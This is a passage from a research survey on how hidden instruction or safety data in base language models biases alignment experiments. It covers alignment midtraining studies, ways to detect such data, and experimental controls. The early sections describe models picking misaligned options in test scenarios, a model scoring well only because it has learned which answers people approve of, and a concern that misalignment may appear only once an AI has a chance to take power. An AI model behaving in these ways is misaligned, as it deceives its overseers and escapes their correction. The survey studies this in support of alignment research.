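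A model given safety data from the start of pretraining trained with that data in the mix for 2.5 times as long as one given it from the 60% point. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. This is a fair argument, but their repeated safety scores seem to come from sampling the same models again, and another pretraining run might change how the models that started at 20% and 60% rank on safety.

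### Do the effects reach larger models and realistic tasks?

Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each version, at about $35,000 per model, and their models are small by current standards. The released Olmo 3 7B, which was trained without their documents, chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, about the same as their final-stage aligned model. Olmo 3 7B also had instruction data in midtraining, a further stage of reinforcement learning and much more pretraining, any of which might explain this result. The documents might therefore add less to a stronger model.

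Their questions also have obvious right answers. GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions are clear, but also that a model can score well if it has learned which answer people approve of. Another critic worried that the training would hide early signs of misalignment and leave the more dangerous kind, which might appear only once an AI had a real chance to take power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures inclinations in simple scenarios, and that their models aren't capable enough for realistic ones.

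OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a larger model. The researchers took a base model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained copies on 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents. They then gave these copies and an unmodified one the same reasoning training, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked as expected, though with smaller gaps. On most tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests in which the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

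The researchers suggest that the documents made alignment more salient to the model, whichever option the fictional AI chose. One of the *Alignment Pretraining* researchers broadly agreed, and added that the team had made the documents in about three days for a narrow experiment, so better documents might have a larger effect. If salience is the explanation, a base model could score better on alignment tests because its corpus contained many articles about AI misbehaving, and a researcher who searched that corpus only for examples of good behaviour would miss the cause.

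Other midtraining documents do have effects that depend on their content. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were meant to follow. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well such effects survive fine-tuning in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and midtrained models on documents about AIs that either follow a fair-allocation charter or choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles lead to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the largest charter-trained model followed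 the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured the cheapest crew, this fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

This fragility should reassure researchers worried about prior tuning, because a little clear evidence in the later training data can override the prior tuning. But many alignment datasets are ambiguous in the same way as the first 8,192 examples, and when they are, the base model's earlier training can determine what the tuned model learns.

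Baines and colleagues also measured how the effect of prior tuning varied with the training method used afterwards. On a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning did. The exact size of this 26-point interaction is uncertain because the team ran most conditions only once and gave the control model fewer midtraining tokens. They also transferred the midtraining changes to a model that its developer had already tuned, so the comparison had no untuned base model.

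## Detecting prior tuning

Researchers who train their own base models know what alignment data they put in, but those who start from a released base model have to look for traces of such data. The checks they can use depend on their access to the model. Anyone can consult documentation and public corpora. Behavioural tests require running the model, likelihood tests require its token probabilities, and embedding tests require its weights.

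Most of these checks can give a false positive when people have written text that resembles an assistant's. They can also miss prior tuning, because each check looks for one kind of trace and the training data may have left another.

### Technical reports and model cards

A technical report's passages on pretraining and midtraining may contain evidence of prior tuning, such as mentions of instruction data, synthetic text or quality filters trained on chatbot answers. The best evidence is an explicit statement. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data, so no behavioural test was needed to establish that its base models had prior tuning. A model card that describes a whole family can still lead to a false positive if the passage on tuning applies only to the chat version.

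A developer's silence about its training data is harder to interpret. Ul Islam and Zaman found that all 41 releases in their audit identified the stages of training, but only three gave an adequate breakdown of the corpus by domain. A typical report therefore discloses that midtraining took place but not what data it used. Ul Islam and Zaman don't assume that a statement about one release holds for the next unless the developer confirms it, and anyone checking a base model should follow the same rule. Meta, for example, listed the sources of LLaMA 1's data and their proportions, but published no equivalent list for Llama 3.1.

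A corpus with a data cutoff before November 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's answers, but it can contain older instruction collections such as FLAN. A later cutoff shows only that the model could have learned from chatbot text. The reported cutoff can also be too early if developers give the date of their last web crawl and then add newer synthetic data.

The way a company offers a model is poor evidence of whether it has been tuned. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that completes text like a base model, although OpenAI had already trained it with RLHF.

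### Searching open corpora

When a developer publishes its training corpus, researchers can search it for text written by AI assistants. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine for such corpora. It sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows, so that all copies of a phrase are next to each other. A binary search through 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

Anyone can use infini-gram to search the corpora listed in its *API Endpoint* documentation, including the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma, DCLM and the full training data of several OLMo 2 models. As of June 2026, the list did not include Olmo 3. Users can count a phrase, or count the places where two phrases occur within 100 tokens of each other.

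Searching for stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" finds chatbot text, while searching for a distinctive sentence from a known collection such as Tülu 3 finds instruction data that a developer added on purpose. Counts of stock phrases need a baseline, because people also quote chatbots and joke about them. The Pile dates from 2020, so a phrase's frequency there shows how often people wrote it before ChatGPT. Reading a sample of the matches also helps, since a news story that mocks a chatbot is much weaker evidence than an answer pasted from one.

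A match in an OLMo 2 index may come from the declared post-training data, in which case it is not evidence about the base model. The index for the 32-billion-parameter model, for example, covers 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion of midtraining data and 1.6 billion of post-training data. The pretraining corpus also has its own index, so a researcher can subtract the number of matches there from the total and read the remaining documents to see which stage they belong to.

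For models with closed corpora, the nearest substitute is the web. The indexes in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* cover Common Crawl's snapshots from January to July 2025. Searches are case-sensitive, so "As an AI" and "as an AI" need separate queries. A match shows that developers could have collected the text, but not that any of them kept it.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds the longest passages of a model's response that also appear word for word in its training data. The tool keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the response, choosing those with the rarest combinations of words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In one example, it traced a step in a competition problem to OLMo 2's post-training data. A researcher could use it in the same way on a base model's refusals or descriptions of itself. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn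 that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output.

Exact search misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source highly. Web pages that chatbots have rewritten should cause the same problem.

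Searching a pretraining corpus can also support an explanation other than hidden tuning for a base model's behaviour. Chan and colleagues attribute some of base models' wrong answers to a kind of teaching text, which they found in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. One example is a passage on a common mistake in applying supply and demand.

### Questions without a template

A model trained only to complete text may continue a question instead of answering it, so a base model that reliably answers may have learned from pairs of questions and answers. To test for this, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition problems from the MATH training set, with no template or instructions. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response answered the question or continued the text, regardless of whether the answer was right.

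The three Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of the questions. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered the smallest share, and the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model". The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, a short text that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering.

Liu and colleagues then measured how the prompt affected accuracy. The average scores on five mathematics tests were:

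| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Worked examples usually help a base model by showing it what to do, but here they lowered the score, and the R1 template made the larger model fail almost completely. The researchers suggest that Alibaba trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, so any other text in the prompt was unfamiliar. They note that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining used question-and-answer data from chat models, which makes this explanation more plausible.

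The choice of template also affects before-and-after comparisons. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the two templates and with the bare question. Given suitable training questions, the model reached about 40% in all three cases, so the apparent gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's template and only 7 with the bare question. Much of the two larger gains came from recovering ability that the template had suppressed.

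A high answering rate can have causes other than prior tuning. MATH is public, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many problems from its test set word for word, so the model may have seen these problems followed by their solutions. Textbooks and forums also put answers after questions. Newly written questions on several subjects would make a better test than old mathematics problems.

The test can miss prior tuning, as the result for DeepSeek-V3-Base shows. DeepSeek itself says the model's web data contained many chatbot answers. A bare question tests how readily a model treats the text as the start of an assistant's answer, not how much it has learned about how assistants answer. When the researchers used the R1 template, the same model wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." People write such phrases too, so they don't prove that the model had learned from another model's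 reasoning, but they show how much a test with a single prompt format can miss.

Liu and colleagues also made a model that could serve as a positive control. They took an existing version of Llama 3.2 3B with extra training on mathematical web text and trained it further on joined questions and answers. Comparing the two models' answering rates would show how well the test detects a known amount of question-and-answer data.

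A related check is to prompt a base model in its family's chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base responded with gibberish and concludes that the chat format comes from post-training. This is reasonable evidence that the model had little training on the template. It doesn't rule out training on conversations, because developers can include them without the template, as the Olmo 3 team did.

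### Identity, refusals and the ends of answers

Asking a base model who made it can reveal whose text it was trained on. Bill Yuchen Lin, who led the work on URIAL, noticed that the base version of Llama 3 8B often answered that OpenAI had built it. He gave no rate, and he noticed this in a demo of URIAL, whose prompt presents the conversation as one with an AI assistant. A model trained on many news articles about ChatGPT could give that answer even if its training data contained no ChatGPT transcripts.

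Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, measured this behaviour systematically. They used a program that repeatedly revises prompts to find ones that make a model contradict its own identity. Their strict score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known system, such as Claude or GPT:

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
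|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

A base model is a better place to look for distillation than its tuned version, though its higher score doesn't mean it had more exposure to another model's text. The tuned model has been through all of the base model's training, so it can't have absorbed less of that text. The researchers conclude that base models show more distillation, but a better explanation for the scores is that developers teach a model its name during post-training, which covers up the earlier trace.

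Prompts can also suggest the false identity. DeepSeek-V3's strict score fell from 25% to 7% when Lee and colleagues counted only prompts with no words about identity. People who checked samples from four models agreed with 96% to 100% of the judge's positive verdicts and 91% to 98% of its negative ones. This agreement shows that the judge classified the responses correctly, but it does not establish that a false identity is a reliable sign of prior tuning.

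As a simple control, the researcher could have the base model continue a news story about an unnamed chatbot and count how often it names OpenAI as the maker. If it names OpenAI as often as it does when asked about itself, its answer about itself shows little beyond general knowledge. The check will not detect any training data from which the developer has removed other companies' names.

The wording of a model's refusals is more informative than their rate. For example, Gemma 2's base model gave polished refusals and LLaMA 1 gave blunt ones, which pointed to different sources. The strongest sign of prior tuning is a refusal that mentions being an AI or offers a safer alternative, from a model that answers harmless requests worded like the harmful ones. The prompt should not describe an assistant, because adding such a description made Pythia refuse every harmful request. Refusals will not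 reveal prior tuning that consisted of, say, worked mathematics.

How a response ends can be another clue. Instruction data teaches a model to stop after one answer, whereas a model trained on long web pages will often run on into another post or question. The researcher can set a generous length limit and record how many responses stop by themselves and what follows in the others. A model could also learn to stop from short documents with one question and one answer, even if it saw no chatbot text. Running on is not evidence of a clean base, because a model trained on long conversations may finish its answer and then invent the user's next message.

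### Tracing a model's source

Provenance tests aim to identify which other model a model learned from. One approach is to compare the two models' answers. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely responses resembled GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and the tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63, while an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. The measure can therefore detect repeated training on the same material, but this is little evidence that it would detect a few chatbot answers scattered through a web corpus. Good answers to the same question will also be somewhat similar, whoever wrote them.

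Another approach is to have a strong AI model name the author of a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was fairly good at recognising early releases of Kimi and Qwen. It attributed nearly every text by the newer Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Qwen3.8 27B to GPT. Since the detector could recognise the earlier models, the researchers suggest that the newer ones have come to write like Claude or GPT.

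Some of these results fit other evidence. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that MiniMax had distilled Claude, and detectors attribute most text by MiniMax M2.5, released that month, to Claude. The results fit less well for Alibaba. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had used Claude to train Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, but the detector attributed most of Qwen3.8's text to GPT. A misattribution can come from either an ordinary detector error or a real resemblance between models, so misattributions alone can't provide an error rate. They also don't show whether a developer used the other model's text before or after producing the base model.

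Shared weaknesses can reveal that one model was built from another. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, studied tokens that models hardly ever see in training and often can't repeat. They found that Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings that also cause trouble for Llama 2, which supported earlier indications that Mistral had built it from a Llama 2 model. This test can detect a shared tokenizer or shared weights, but not training on another model's answers. Researchers can still use it to identify supposedly independent base models that may share a parent, along with any tuning the parent received.

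### Loss on known instruction data

A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to text from a known instruction dataset. This is a form of membership inference, which means testing whether particular text was in the training data.

A low loss is not enough, because instruction data is often simple and repetitive. The test needs fresh text of the same kind, preferably new responses from the same chatbot to new prompts of the same type. It also needs a reference model that has not seen the instruction set. For each text i, let

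dᵢ = loss of the reference model on i − loss of the tested model on i.

The measure of exposure is then

average of dᵢ over the known set − average of dᵢ over the fresh set.

A positive result means that the tested model's advantage over the reference is larger on the known set than on similar new text.

The result is much more reliable for a whole dataset than for a single document. As an invented example, suppose that the true difference is 0.05 and that dᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets. A researcher who takes one text from each set and guesses that the one with the higher dᵢ is from the known set will be right only 53% of the time. With 1,000 texts in each set, the standard error of the difference is

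0.5 × √(2/1000) ≈ 0.022,

so the same small difference is more than twice the standard error.

A false positive can arise if the fresh prompts are harder or concern more recent events. A false negative can arise if the reference model has also seen the data, or if one pass over the data among trillions of other tokens had too small an effect to detect.

The same method can test for exposure to assistants' writing in general, which is often more relevant to alignment research than exposure to any particular dataset. The researcher collects new questions, each answered by both a person and a chatbot. If the tested model's advantage over the reference model is larger on the chatbot's answers, the tested model has probably learned from similar text. However, chatbots write more predictably than people, and a stronger model may benefit more from this even without prior exposure. The reference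 model should therefore be about as capable as the tested one, but recent models that are this capable and have not been exposed to chatbot text are hard to find.

When only text output is available, a researcher can test for memorised examples. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the start of an example and the name of its dataset, and asked for the rest. They sampled ten examples from each split of a dataset, such as training or test, and counted the split as contaminated if GPT-4 judged one completion to be an exact match or two to be near matches. The results agreed with human experts' labels in 92% to 100% of cases. When they deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets, the method detected all three.

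The experts labelled the completions without access to the training data, so their agreement doesn't show how often the method misses training data that a model can't reproduce. Ten examples may also be too few to detect instruction data that appeared only once in training. If a model can reproduce 5% of a dataset, there is a 60% chance that ten random examples will include none of the memorised ones, but only a 0.6% chance with a hundred. For a base model, the researcher should supply the beginning of the conversation as plain text, because the model may not follow a request to complete it. An exact match doesn't prove that the developer added the dataset, because popular examples can also reach a model through copies on the web.

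### Embeddings of chat tokens

The special tokens in a chat template are rare in ordinary text. If a base model has learned to use them, its developer has probably trained it on templated conversations. A researcher with access to the weights can inspect each token's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the token inside the model. Each token has an input embedding for reading it and an output embedding for predicting it, although some models use the same numbers for both.

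Land and Bartolo developed two ways of finding tokens that a model has hardly been trained on. The simpler one is to measure the length of a token's input embedding. Many developers use weight decay, which keeps shrinking a model's parameters towards zero. Nothing counteracts this for a token that never appears in training, so its input embedding becomes short.

The other measure uses output embeddings. At every step, training makes all the tokens that were not the right answer less likely, so tokens that are never right end up pointing in a similar direction. Let u be the average output embedding of some tokens that are known to be unused. For token i, with output embedding Eᵢ, the distance is

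Cᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

A value near 0 means that the token looks untrained.

They checked these measures on OLMo 1.7 7B, whose training data is public. Both measures tracked how often each token appeared in that data, from never to very often. The researchers also tried to make the model repeat each of 49,575 tokens and found 191 that it almost never produced. The 2% of tokens that looked least trained included 175 of these, so a search limited to that group would have missed about 8% of them.

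A base model can have a trained chat token without having been tuned on conversations. Land and Bartolo often found that markers they expected to be unused had appeared in training, probably because programmers include them in code and in guides to language models. Comparing a chat token with tokens of known frequency would help distinguish the two cases, since a few tutorials should leave a much weaker trace than a million conversations.

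The check can also miss chat data that has no special tokens, such as the conversations in Olmo 3's midtraining mix. The length of the input embedding is uninformative if the developer didn't use weight decay, as with the first OLMo model.

Llama 3 8B shows why one check isn't enough. PyTorch's documentation describes the base model's extra special tokens as untrained, and a developer who released a repaired copy, *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, found that the weights of three chat tokens were zero. This test shows no sign of prior tuning, but the same model often named OpenAI as its maker. Both results could be true if the model learned about assistants from web pages or from conversations that didn't use Meta's template.

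### Applying the checks to Qwen3.5-9B-Base

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base is a useful example because its documentation is ambiguous and its weights are public. A researcher who wants to use it as a baseline could proceed as follows.

1. **Read the documentation.** In its model card, the Qwen team calls the model "pre-trained only" but gives its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second line may have been copied from the chat version's card, which would also explain why the card praises the family's reinforcement learning. On the Qwen model's discussion page, a researcher asked whether it had received instruction tuning, preference tuning or midtraining on assistants' responses. As of July 2026, nobody had replied. Alibaba's disclosure about Qwen2 makes instruction data likely, but it doesn't automatically apply to Qwen3.5.

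2. **Search the corpus.** There is no public corpus to search. Searching the 2025 web crawls can show how common an assistant's phrase was online, but not whether Alibaba kept the pages.

3. **Check the chat tokens.** The Qwen team has already disclosed that it trained the tokens that open and close a turn. It did so to help users who fine-tune the model with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves most of the weights unchanged. Unless the team copied these embeddings from another model, the base model must have seen text containing the tokens. The embeddings can't show whether this was a small technical exercise or a large set of conversations. Comparing them with those of common words and of unused special tokens would give a rough idea.

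4. **Test the behaviour.** Since the model refused 97.5% of harmful requests in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, the next step is to read the refusals and repeat the test with harmless requests. The researcher should also ask 500 newly written questions without a template, record how the answers end, and ask who made the model. Pythia 12B and Olmo 3 Base should get the same prompts, since Pythia's training corpus is older than ChatGPT and Olmo 3 Base has documented instruction data.

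5. **Compare losses.** The researcher can measure the loss on new answers by people and by chatbots, using the method described above. Claude's answers would be a sensible choice for one set, given Anthropic's report that Alibaba used Claude to train the Qwen3.5 family.

Qwen3.5-9B-Base's trained chat tokens and refusal rate both point to prior tuning. This evidence is enough to reject the model as a clean baseline, even if the remaining tests all come back negative. Those tests would help establish what kind of assistant text the model learned from.

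### What the checks can't establish

No current test can prove that a base model has had no prior tuning. If none of 500 responses shows a trait, the researcher can be 95% confident that it appears in less than about 0.6% of responses, but only for prompts like those in the test. Korbak and colleagues' models, for instance, would have looked ordinary to a tester who didn't know about their "good" and "bad" markers.

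False positive rates are also hard to measure. To find out how often a clean model fails a test, researchers need several models they know to be clean. Old models qualify, but they are less capable, and researchers can mistake a difference in ability for a difference in exposure. Even Arcee AI's TrueBase, one of the few recent candidates, was probably trained on a large amount of synthetic text.

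The tests can't reliably distinguish preference tuning from training on text that a preference-tuned model wrote, because both can produce the same probabilities. They are little better at showing whether a developer added such text deliberately or collected it from the web along with other pages. This matters less to a researcher choosing a baseline than to someone accusing a developer of concealment, since either source can bias an experiment.

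The tests also cannot predict how much prior tuning will change a particular method's result, because base models that score alike can diverge after identical tuning, as Akter and colleagues' models did. A trace of prior tuning in the base model shows that a comparison may be biased, but measuring the bias requires training more than one model.

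## Controlling for prior tuning

A researcher who suspects prior tuning can choose a cleaner base model, give every model the same tuning before comparing them, or add runs that should show no effect. If none of these is practical, they can still limit the claim to what the experiment supports.

### Base models from before ChatGPT

The simplest control is a base model whose training data is too old to contain ChatGPT's answers, such as Pythia, LLaMA 1 or OpenAI's davinci-002. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which scientists value because it predates contamination from atomic tests.

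These models are weak by current standards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K. If two methods both fail on such a model, researchers learn little about which is better. If a method does worse on Pythia than on Qwen, the cause could be Pythia's cleaner data or its lower ability. OpenAI has not released davinci-002's weights, so researchers can't study its internals or train it however they like.

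Several teams have recently trained models only on historical text, which predates chatbot output by decades. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, trained on English text published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* presents Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which covers Polish text from before 1918, lists other such models, including the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

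Luo and colleagues tested several of these base models alongside two trained on modern text. Random guessing would score about 25%:

| Base model | Parameters | Latest text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 65.9% |

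Part of the deficit comes from the tests, which use modern language and require modern knowledge. But historical text is also scarce. TypewriterLM's corpus has 54 billion tokens, and even after about 2.6 passes through it, the model had trained on less than 3% as many tokens as Olmo 3.

talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a second base model, trained on modern text, for controlled comparisons. It has the same architecture as Talkie and used the same amount of training computation. A researcher could apply a method to both models and see whether the result changes. However, chatbot text is only a small part of what people have written since 1930, so a different result could come from other differences in the training data.

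Tuning can introduce modern influence into a base model trained only on historical text. Talkie's developers made a chat version from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, without modern chat transcripts or instruction data. They then applied DPO with a modern language model as the judge, which introduced that model's preferences. Luo and colleagues set stricter limits on the text, allowing their tuned model's responses to use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the instructions for their 1,000 main examples, and a language model helped select them.

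That experiment nearly repeats LIMA on a base model that can't have learned from chatbots. Luo and colleagues report that their tuned models were comparable with other historical models whose tuning relied on modern language models. Because this comparison is between weak models, it doesn't show how well 1,000 examples work in absolute terms.

Later text can leak into a model's training data even when the cutoff is a century ago. Luo and colleagues mention a model of nineteenth-century London texts that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", and they note that Talkie correctly named the US president in 1936. These leaks matter less here than they would to a historian, because they aren't assistant text. The larger limitation for alignment research is that these models have no knowledge of computers, so they could be useful for studying obedience or agreement with a stated opinion,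 but not requests for malware.

Some model families have a separate model for each year. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes ChronoGPT, with checkpoints from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. Researchers could compare the 2021 and 2024 checkpoints, which fall before and after ChatGPT's release and share roughly the same developer's recipe. But the largest model in the yearly families that Luo and colleagues list has 4 billion parameters, and the web changed in other ways over those years.

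### Several families and earlier checkpoints

Repeating an experiment on several model families was useful in RLVR research because it showed that random rewards helped Qwen models much more than Llama and OLMo models. It is less useful when all the families have had similar prior tuning, since the results may then agree because of that tuning. Testing three recent families with undisclosed data is therefore a weaker check than testing one such family and one with a public corpus.

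Fully open models let researchers see a base model's exposure to tuning data, but don't eliminate it. Besides Olmo, Ettinger and colleagues count Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open. With Olmo 3, a researcher can do as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did and start from the end of the first training stage, before the developers added instructions and thinking traces.

This earlier checkpoint may still have learned from chatbot answers on the web. It is also weaker, because it lacks the mathematics and code that midtraining adds along with the instructions, so a method may do worse on it for reasons other than the missing instructions. A very early checkpoint can be useless for comparing methods. The one in Mao and colleagues' experiment barely improved even with correct rewards.

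### Matched midtraining runs

A better control is to midtrain two copies of the same checkpoint on the same number of tokens, one with instruction data and one without. The copies should then differ in ability much less than an early and a late checkpoint do. The Olmo team used this design to measure how much instructions and thinking traces added to its benchmark scores.

This costs far less than training a clean model from the start. Ettinger and colleagues midtrained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 twice, using 100 billion tokens and 512 GPUs per run. The two runs took place in parallel and lasted about a day and a half, including merging and testing. At the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, each cost at most about $37,000, roughly 2% of the cost of pretraining. The team also released a 10-billion-token sample of the mix for cheaper experiments.

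The text that replaces instruction data in the control can change the model's abilities. The Olmo team tried a mix with more web text, questions and instructions but no mathematics, code or thinking traces. Its mathematics score was 27.5, compared with 57.3 for the final mix. Replacing worked solutions with ordinary web pages would therefore make the control worse at mathematics as well as less tuned. Human writing on the same subjects would be a better replacement.

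The two copies can also score differently by chance. Merging the two 32-billion-parameter runs, which differed only in their random seeds, improved the mathematics score by 2.9 points over one and 1.6 over the other, so the seeds alone had made a difference of 1.3 points. Removing instructions and traces lowered the average benchmark score by 1.9 points, so one pair of runs isn't enough to establish an effect of that size.

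Both models in a matched pair also share any chatbot text that was in the pretraining corpus. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding instruction data to a model that may already have been trained on some chatbot text. The effect on a model trained on none could be larger or smaller.

### Giving every model the same tuning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tune every model on the same task before comparing them, rather than looking for models without prior tuning. If further tuning eventually stops helping, enough of it should bring all the models to the same level of preparation.

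Their study covers 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They chose models whose technical reports don't mention fine-tuning and whose number of training tokens is known. They estimated each model's pretraining computation C as 6 × parameters × tokens, and then fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where A is the model's accuracy, r the accuracy of random guessing, c the point on the log scale at which models start to beat chance, and ε random error. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

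For MMLU, the researchers tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. They trained each model for three passes through the data.

They then checked whether they could produce the gap themselves. They took only the older models, tuned copies of the larger ones on the same data, and compared the copies with the originals. Finally, they gave both groups the full tuning:

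| Comparison | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after equal tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuned copies and untuned older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after equal tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are the strongest part of the study, because the researchers knew what had caused the gap and the correction removed it. They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and GSM8K accuracy. It was right 73.9% of the time for models as released, but 52.5%, barely better than guessing, when the older models had been tuned.

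Even this much tuning does not seem to have erased real differences between models along with the false ones. After tuning, pretraining computation still explained about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores, so stronger models still scored higher. Tuning settings that favoured older models also seem unlikely to explain the small gap between older and newer models. When the researchers gave the newer ones the best of five learning rates on MMLU, the gap was still only half a point.

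The method assumes that tuning has diminishing returns. Suppose x units of tuning add 20(1 − e⁻ˣ) points to a model's score. A model with one unit of prior tuning then scores 12.6 points higher than a model with none. After both receive three more units, the gap is 20(e⁻³ − e⁻⁴), or about 0.6 points. If each unit always added the same number of points, equal tuning would leave the gap unchanged.

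The tuning data also has to resemble the test for this control to work well. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Questions in MMLU-Pro have ten options, while most of the tuning data had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the hardest MATH problems, the lead barely fell, from 1.6 to 1.3 points.

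Tuning all the models took about 10,000 GPU-hours, much more than the 400 needed to test them. At the Olmo team's price, the tuning would cost $20,000, which a large study could afford.

### Later work on equal tuning

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark and checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without this fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs on average before fine-tuning and 88% after.

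This suggests that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of fine-tuning problems, such as a lack of improvement in over a fifth of the models. Their average therefore covers only benchmarks on which tuning works. They present the method as a measure of what a model can achieve after adaptation, to be used alongside ordinary testing.

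They also found an indicator that requires no tuning. How well base models predicted web text from 2025 was a good guide to their benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, compared with only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. A researcher could therefore use loss on recent text to find base models of similar ability, which may be better than matching their benchmark scores. However, the study ranked models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a measure that separates small models from large ones may not separate models of the same size. The measure may also work less well for base models trained on a lot of instruction data.

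The choice of tuning data can itself distort a comparison. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. The model's MATH-500 score differed by over 16 points depending on the dataset.

Wang and Heckel therefore replaced the dataset with reinforcement learning in two steps. They first trained each model on one problem with a known answer, then on the test questions themselves, rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points before this training, but the lead almost disappeared afterward. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions and kept a consistent advantage.

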